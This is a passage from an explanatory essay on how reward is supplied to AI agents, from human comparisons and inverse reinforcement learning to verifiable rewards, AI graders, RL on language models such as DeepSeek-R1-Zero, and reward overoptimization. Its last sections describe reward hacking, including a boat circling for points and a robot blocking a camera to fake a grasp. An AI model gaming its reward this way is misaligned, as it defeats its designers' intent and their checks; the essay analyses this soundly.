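People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. This makes the method practical, but the reward model is only reliable for behaviour similar to what people have judged. When people made all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. People therefore have to keep comparing clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

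Developers use the same method to train chatbots and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies instead of two clips, and the reward model gives each whole reply a number.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Reward could be supplied with less effort by inferring what people want from what they already do. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. Behaviour would reveal a lot if people always did what was best for their goals, but they forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot work out a person's goals from behaviour without making assumptions about the person's mistakes.

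A person can be described as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. If a woman plays chess every Sunday and usually loses, at least four explanations fit what the observer sees.

| Explanation | Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to win but plays badly | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Tries to get a high reward, but makes a beginner's mistakes |
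| She wants to lose but has her goals backwards | −1 for a win, +1 for a loss | Reverses the sign of the reward, then plans like the first planner |
| She wants nothing | Always 0 | Makes these moves whatever the reward is |
| She wants to make exactly these moves | 1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | Takes whatever action pays most at once |

More observation wouldn't help, because all four explanations still fit perfectly even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Any reward function fits the person's behaviour when paired with some planner. An agent that picks one of these rewards and maximises it on the woman's behalf could do her serious harm.

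Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the data, doesn't work here either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the woman's moves. The last two in the table contain little beyond a list of those moves, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The first has to describe her wishes and her mistakes separately, which they argue takes a longer program. The second is the first with a couple of minus signs added, so simplicity barely distinguishes the explanation that she wants to win from the explanation that she wants to lose.

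The result depends on the programming language, as it does with the Legg–Hutter measure, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has managed to define precisely.

Anyone watching the woman would still say that she wants to win. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about how human beings go wrong. The result rules out learning goals from observation alone, but a machine might still learn them if its designers supplied the same assumptions.

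The Bradley–Terry formula already assumes that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. If Christiano's team had assumed the opposite, the same 900 answers would have taught Hopper to avoid backflips. The formula also treats mistakes as random, so that they average out over many comparisons, but systematic mistakes don't average out. If people consistently prefer a confident reply to a correct one, the reward model will learn to score confident replies higher, and more comparisons will only reinforce this error.

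### Work that people cannot judge

Some work is too difficult for people to judge. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, a large company's computer network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects might take years to appear. Even when people can judge a result, doing so may take too long. A reward for writing fantasy novels would require somebody to read a whole novel each time.

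Leike and colleagues suggest using AI systems to help people judge an agent's work, a method they call recursive reward modelling. To judge a novel, for example, one assistant could summarise the plot, another could check the grammar and a third could follow how the characters develop. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge whether an assistant had done it well, so ordinary reward modelling could train the assistants. The user would then judge novels with their help. The agent trained with those judgements could help to judge a harder task, and so on.

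The method requires judging to be easier than doing at every stage. This holds for some problems in computer science. Finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once and returns home can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging whether "yes" is correct is as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

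They leave open whether errors would build up from one stage to the next. If the summarising assistant overlooks holes in the plot, the novelist can earn full reward for a story that makes no sense. The user also has to divide up the judging without leaving anything out, because the agent may do anything with an aspect nobody checks. They suggest training one agent to propose how to divide the judging and another to point out what is missing.

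### Rewards that a program can check

A short program can check the route between towns, so no person needs to judge it. Verifiable rewards apply the same idea to any task where an automatic check can determine whether the agent succeeded.

| Task | Automatic check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematics problem with a known answer | Compare the final answers | Bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer |
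| Writing a program | Run it on a set of tests | Mistakes in cases that the tests don't cover |
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | Run a proof checker | A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |
| Booking a meeting on a computer | Look for the meeting in the calendar | Other appointments that the agent deleted |
| Replying in under 100 words | Count the words | Whether the reply is any good |

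Proof checking comes closest to the win-or-lose reward in Go. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then worked with a proof checker to generate another hundred million, more than any team of people could have marked.

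Language models can learn from checks in a similar way. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simple method to train R1, a model it released in January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a score that depends on how it did compared with the others:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and two reach the right answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each successful attempt a score of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat what it wrote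 in the failed ones. This is almost as crude as AlphaGo's first use of self-play, since every word in a successful attempt gets the same credit, even the words in mistaken steps.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. In Go, self-play keeps the program's chance of winning near a half, but here developers have to find problems of the right difficulty. The model must also succeed now and then before this training starts, which it can do because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

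Verifiable rewards cover more than mathematics and code, because much office work also leaves records that a program can check. For many tasks, though, a program cannot check what matters most. For example, it can confirm that a condolence letter is short and spells the dead man's name correctly, but it cannot confirm that the letter is kind.

### Rubrics and AI graders

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid, like the marking scheme for an exam. An AI grader, usually another language model, checks the answer against each item. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

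Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father has sudden chest pain. A doctor might write the following rubric.

| Item | Points | Does the reply satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance immediately | 5 | Yes |
| Tells him not to let his father drive to hospital | 2 | No |
| Does not claim to know the cause | 2 | No |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes |

A doctor can write a rubric that gives points for specific features of a reply, such as mentioning an ambulance. A reply that earns 6 points out of 10 gets a reward of 0.6. The grader needs less expertise than the doctor, because checking whether a reply mentions an ambulance is much easier than judging whether it is good medical advice. Partial credit also helps training, because it separates better replies from worse ones even when the model never produces a perfect one.

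Researchers already use rubrics to test models outside mathematics and code. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics written by doctors to grade replies in thousands of health conversations. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as the reward when training models on medical and science questions. Their models did better on HealthBench than models trained with a grader that gave each reply a single overall score. But HealthBench also grades replies with a rubric and an AI grader, so this result doesn't show whether the replies would help patients.

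A rubric may leave something out. For example, a reply could earn all ten points while recommending a harmful home remedy if the rubric doesn't penalize that. For some tasks, experts can't agree on a rubric, so the AI grader has to rely on its own judgement, either by giving an overall mark or by choosing the better of two answers.

### How well models judge research proposals

Choosing a research project is a good example, because a bad choice can waste months and nobody can check it in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field then rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers working on each question.

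At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their marks in pairs and revised them. In 17% of disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers expected different results from the experiments, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% on judgements that the first researcher felt strongly confident about.

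Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of answers that a strongly confident researcher had marked at least two points apart. They estimate that another experienced researcher would prefer the same answer in these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 barely differs from a guesser. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and even if all of them were guessing, one might well have reached 60% by luck. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and rose similarly when it marked one proposal at a time.

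Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. When both proposals addressed the same question, models put too much weight on how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

One reader objected in the online discussion of *TASTE* that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to show what they could do. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including time for discussion, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Longer reading might raise both scores. The test also does not measure whether the preferred proposals would lead to better research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and employs Joren and Benton, explains that the test uses cases where people agree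 because human judgement is the only thing to compare a model with on the tasks that are hardest to verify.

AI graders can still be useful despite these results. A model that can't choose between two research projects may still be able to check whether a reply mentions an ambulance. But the results suggest that graders are least reliable on work for which nobody has managed to write a rubric, which is where developers need them most. Models asked whether a research plan is sound also tend to approve too many unsound ones, and stricter instructions make them reject more of the good ones.

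### Rewards measured in the world

Silver and Sutton think that relying on expert opinion limits what an agent can learn. In most human feedback, the expert approves or rejects an action before seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that is better than the expert realises, because the expert will rate it poorly. A Go professional rating AlphaGo's 37th move when it was played might well have called it a mistake, whereas AlphaGo's reward depended on whether it went on to win the game.

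"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes grounded rewards, which come from measuring the consequences of an agent's actions. A language tutor could be rewarded according to its student's exam results, and an agent searching for stronger materials according to measurements of their strength. People can still supply grounded rewards by reporting effects they have experienced. For example, the opinion of someone who has eaten a cake counts as a measurement, while a cook's opinion of the recipe is a judgement made in advance.

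Silver and Sutton repeat the reward-is-enough hypothesis, but accept that users don't seem able to direct an agent with one fixed reward signal towards whatever they want. They propose a reward that changes with the user's goal. A neural network takes in the agent's exchanges with the user and its observations of the world, selects the measurements relevant to the goal, and combines them into one number.

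Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness, and her watch records her resting heart rate, sleep and steps. The network might start by giving a reward of 0.1 for each beat per minute her resting heart rate falls, 0.2 for each extra hour of sleep a night, and 0.1 for each extra thousand steps a day (these numbers are invented). The assistant tries two plans for a few weeks each.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward at first | Reward after correction |
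|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening runs | −5 | −1 hour | +4,000 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Lunchtime walks | −2 | +½ hour | +2,500 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The evening runs produce more reward, so the assistant recommends them. But the user says she is exhausted and unhappy with the plan. In response, the network raises the value of an hour's sleep from 0.2 to 0.6, so the walks now produce more reward. Her watch takes measurements day and night, while she only occasionally has to say how satisfied she is. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can direct a large amount of learning in this way.

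The arrangement resembles Singh and colleagues' simulation of a bird, except that the goal is the user's satisfaction and a network constructs the inner reward. Singh and colleagues could test each inner reward over whole simulated lifetimes, but the assistant has one user and a few weeks for each plan.

Silver and Sutton only sketch the idea. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that they don't explain how the network would choose which observations to reward, which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how later evidence should change what the agent has already learned. The fitness example runs into all of these problems. The user's complaint isn't enough to determine whether she is tired because she sleeps less or because she runs too far. The network could just as well have lowered the value of steps, and the assistant would then have recommended less exercise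 instead of more sleep. This is a milder form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since many different rewards are consistent with the same complaint.

Some consequences also come too late or are too small to learn from. The benefits of exercise may take decades to appear. In another of Silver and Sutton's examples, an agent's reward is based on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but the agent could hardly detect the effect of its own actions among everyone else's. They suggest that an agent could learn a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, such as how a user's sleep would change if she joined a gym. MuZero also planned with a learned model, but it could play millions of games to test its predictions.

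## Has reinforcement learning made language models more generally able?

Language models learn a great deal before they earn any of these rewards. A developer first trains a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Predicting how a recipe, a proof or a quarrel continues takes some knowledge of cooking, mathematics and people, so this stage gives the model its breadth. Developers call the result a base model. Reinforcement learning then improves the model on tasks that its developers can reward.

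Developers usually mix reinforcement learning with further training on human examples, so it is hard to tell how much of a finished model's generality comes from reward. In early 2025 DeepSeek published an experiment that separated the two.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of the R1 model, with reinforcement learning straight after text prediction. Developers normally train a base model on many worked answers between these two stages. DeepSeek skipped this step because the team suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model tried.

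The base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. The reward had two equally weighted parts, neither of which depended on the content of the reasoning. One was for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and the other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6% before reinforcement learning to 77.9% afterwards, well above the average human contestant. When the model answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. DeepSeek's first report gave the final average as 71.0%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats that figure.

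R1-Zero also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using "wait" far more often as it went back over its reasoning. Nobody had rewarded any of this directly. Silver and colleagues predicted this kind of by-product, because checking an answer helps to get it right.

The training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. AlphaGo Zero played a similar number of games, 4.9 million, in its three-day run. But AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, whereas R1-Zero could already solve about one AIME problem in six. A model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve one. Guo and colleagues therefore give the base model much of the credit. It had been trained on enough mathematics to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement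 learning to select and improve.

### New ability or more reliable ability?

If the base model already produces good solutions now and then, reinforcement learning may only make them more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

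pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 20% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base, A | Base, B | Base, average | Trained, A | Trained, B | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 54% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
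| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model scores four times as high as the base model when each gets one attempt, but far lower when each gets a hundred. This is because training made the model reliable at A and unable to do B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, training improved the larger model's performance on first attempts, but its base model was about 9 points ahead when each was allowed 128 attempts. In another run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On AIME, the base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could.

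Some of the base models' successes could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made a thousand random guesses would have a 63% chance of getting the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues checked the base model's reasoning on the questions it solved least often. It had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions from a set of school word problems, and for five of six from AIME. The programming results are similar, and it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

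Their hand checks covered few problems, however, and Wen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They had a second model check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME even with many attempts. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often a base model reaches a right answer through bad reasoning, and on whether another model can reliably detect that reasoning.

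Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 outperformed its base model however many attempts the two were given. A network of that size could therefore learn better reasoning than it had learned from reward alone. However, R1 had learned its own reasoning partly from reward, starting from a base model almost a hundred times larger.

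The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites a finding that random or wrong rewards can work as well as correct ones for models such as Qwen2.5-Math. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from behaviors the model already had. Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math as one of their models, and results from such a model may not apply to others.

### Longer training

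Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result. They suspect the models explored too little, partly because there are so many possible sentences to try, and partly because each model answered in one go instead of acting, seeing what happened and trying again. When they raised the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32, the trained model improved slightly at large k but still fell behind its base model.

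In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia ran a longer experiment, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions with checkable requirements. The trained model beat the original model across a wide range of k, and it solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved in any number of attempts. It gained most where the original was weak. On some mathematics tests where the original was strong, the trained model's advantage shrank or disappeared at large k, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

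This is good evidence that reward can add abilities, at least in small models and on tasks their earlier training neglected. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning by distillation, so it was not a plain base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Ordering problems from easy to hard could plausibly help by keeping them within the model's reach.

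The distinction between new and more reliable ability also breaks down on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete a proof that it would almost certainly have failed to complete in a thousand attempts. Most of the problems in these experiments are short enough for a base model to solve by chance, so the experiments may understate how much reliability matters on longer tasks.

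### Does training on mathematics help with anything else?

A model could improve at mathematics without becoming more general. To develop R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of conversational examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics, code and logic, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Guo and colleagues tested the model before and after the reinforcement learning.

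| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| IF-Eval | Following exact instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Replies a grader prefers | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| ArenaHard | Replies a grader prefers, harder requests | 77.0 | 73.2 |

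Most of the gain on factual questions came from restoring accuracy that the model had lost when it was trained on the conversational examples. R1-Zero, which never saw those examples, had scored 30.3 on SimpleQA. The same is true of AIME, where R1-Zero had scored 77.9. MMLU-Pro is better evidence that reinforcement learning carried over to other tasks, because R1-Zero had scored only 68.9 on it, although many MMLU-Pro questions involve mathematics or science.

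The model's conversational skill hardly changed until DeepSeek added general writing to the training examples and used reward models for helpfulness. It then improved a great deal, and the finished R1 scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval and 92.3 on ArenaHard.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other areas. The team then trained one model on mathematics alone, once with reinforcement learning and once by having it imitate worked solutions. The version trained with reinforcement learning generalised well to other areas, while the version trained by imitation often lost general abilities it had before. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning uses text the model wrote itself, so it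 changes the model less than training it to copy somebody else's style.

Whether gains carry over to other areas also depends on the text the base model was trained on. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models in six areas. The models improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in that text, even when the rewarded problems came from another area. They improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are less common, only when they were trained on those tasks. If this holds for larger models, reward can have broad effects, but mainly in areas that are already common in the base model's training text.

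Progress across the field shows this pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found that progress had sped up on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories had targeted both subjects, and computers can easily check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up in the same way.

### Theorems, long tasks and judgement in late 2026

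Since then, AI systems have gone well beyond school contests and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In October, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9%.

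The models could not have copied these solutions, which were not in any text they could have read, but it is unclear how much of the ability came from reward. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics, but a new model usually has better text training than its predecessor as well. Separating the two effects would take a before-and-after comparison like the one for R1-Zero. Search also matters, because a laboratory with thousands of agents and a proof checker can use a success that comes up once in ten thousand attempts, which is a very large k in the terms of Yue and colleagues.

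METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests a wider range of work. Its main measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. By January 2026, its collection had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). For its November update, METR added much longer tasks and some with no definite right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, use these tests to judge how far public models could speed up AI research. In METR's original results, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially in the update.

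Models did worse at tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are also getting better at designing tests. A year ago METR rated them "clearly below the bar" at this, and it now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A design can evidently come close to METR's standard and still not be one that METR would use. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR can count successes on a checkable task, but for test design it has only its staff's opinions of a few designs.

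Performance on everyday work is also lower than one might expect from the time horizons. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, projects task lengths from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected lengths are 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. METR did not measure the projected lengths directly.

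Errors in METR's timing of people probably can't explain a gap of that size. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for human failures and for tasks that few people had tried. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, but a large systematic error in the human times would change them by only a factor of 2.3.

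If training with reward mostly improves the abilities that developers can reward, it would produce a gap between checkable and uncheckable work. That explanation also fits the TASTE results, in which models performed close to chance when choosing between research proposals. But employees' tasks differ from METR's in other ways. They may depend on a conversation the model never saw or an unwritten office habit, which would make them hard for a new employee too. METR's comparison doesn't separate the effect of reward from the effects of these differences.

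### Learning without human text

Some of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning think starting from human text is a mistake, or at least a limit. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. Computer Weekly (2026) describes it as "anti-LLM" in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* and says the company plans to build "superlearners".

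Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that laboratories have used up most of the good human text in subjects such as mathematics and science, and that this text does not include discoveries nobody has made yet. They add that an AI that only imitates people would inherit their mistakes. One trained on the writing of 300 years ago would have explained the physical world with Newton's mechanics. To do better, it would have had to make predictions, run experiments and revise its ideas.

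The theorems of 2026 weaken the case for starting over without human data, because systems that began with human text have since gone beyond it. They are less of a problem for the rest of the argument, because practice with automatic checks is a form of learning from experience. Silver and Sutton had already cited AlphaProof, which started from human proofs, as an early example.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and his co-founder, his former student Khurram Javed, explain their plans in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. A language model's network normally stops changing when training ends, whereas Sutton thinks an agent should learn all the time.

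Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's beliefs about it are approximations that need constant correction. They call training on synthetic, or program-generated, data "a big mistake". On this view, a larger XLand would not be enough, because an agent would still have to keep learning after it left. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter network that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

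A network that keeps learning tends to lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm named continual backprop. The published evidence for the algorithm concerns a different problem, which is that networks gradually get worse at learning new things. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. An ordinary network got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, because its ability to learn had declined. Continual backprop prevents this decline by regularly resetting a few of the network's least useful units, but that doesn't show that the network will remember earlier tasks.

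Public accounts of both companies so far describe plans, funding and staff, but no results that can be compared with those of language models. Three of the people who joined Ineffable in September worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system that did far worse without human games to learn from. An agent that starts without human text will have the same difficulty finding good strategies, in a world with far more possible strategies than StarCraft.

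## What happens when the written reward differs from what was wanted?

An agent that learned everything from reward would have no other source for its goals, so a mistake in the reward could do a lot of damage. Even narrow agents have learned the wrong behavior from a flawed reward. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points. The boat went in circles collecting power-ups instead of racing.

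The result is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The designer rewards a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what they want, and the agent finds a way to score well on the proxy without doing what the designer wanted. Go largely avoids this problem because winning is the whole aim and can be rewarded directly.

### A vacuum cleaner that makes a mess

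Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward of 1 for each gram of dust it sucks up in an hour. The flat has 100 grams of dust on the floor, and the family wants the floor clean at the end of the hour.

| Stage of training | What the robot does | Reward | Dust left |
|---|---|---|---|
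| 1 | Wanders about | 20 | 80 g |
| 2 | Cleans half the flat | 50 | 50 g |
| 3 | Cleans the whole flat | 100 | 0 g |
| 4 | Cleans it, empties its bag on the carpet and collects most of the heap | 180 | 20 g |
| 5 | Empties its bag three times | 360 | 40 g |

Up to stage 3, each one-gram increase in reward means one gram less dirt on the floor. After that, the reward more than triples while the floor gets dirtier. A designer who saw only the first three stages would have no reason to doubt the reward.

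The designer could switch to a camera that checks the floor, but a camera is a proxy too. In 2017 a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model scored this as a grasp.

### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J be a policy's expected return. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

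J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Going from π to π′ then raises the written reward and makes the real outcome worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen is harmless, because no set of rooms earns more than another while being worth less to the owner.

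The proxy reward stops being harmless once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten averages a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9, so the worse policy now has the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If those frequencies are treated as coordinates, the return under each reward rises fastest in one direction. When the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Such a step is always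 available when random policies are allowed, but it may not be when the agent is limited to deterministic policies, which are separate points with gaps between them. In any finite set of policies that behave differently, a proxy can therefore differ from the true reward without being hackable.

The theorem also covers policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, so considering only those doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values. They recommend limiting either the policies an agent can use or how hard training optimises, and checking the trained agent before anyone relies on it.

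The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't predict that hacking will happen. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only pair of policies it ranks in the wrong order includes one that training would never find, and Skalse and colleagues call this definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser one, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking means earning less true reward than that policy. If the family's old vacuum cleaner left 50 grams of dust, the robot at stage 5 is not hacking by this definition, even though it keeps tipping dust on the carpet.

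### How hard can training push a reward model?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how the true score rises and then falls as a model is optimized against a proxy reward model. Paying people for enough judgements to measure the true score would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". It judged 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on those judgements to serve as proxies.

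The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is to have the language model write n replies and keep the one the proxy scores highest. The larger n is, the further the chosen replies drift from what the model would normally write. A standard measure of this drift is the KL divergence, which here is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α reflects how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly it starts to mislead. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these scores.

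| Replies to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's own score keeps rising throughout the table. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested n as high as 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula.

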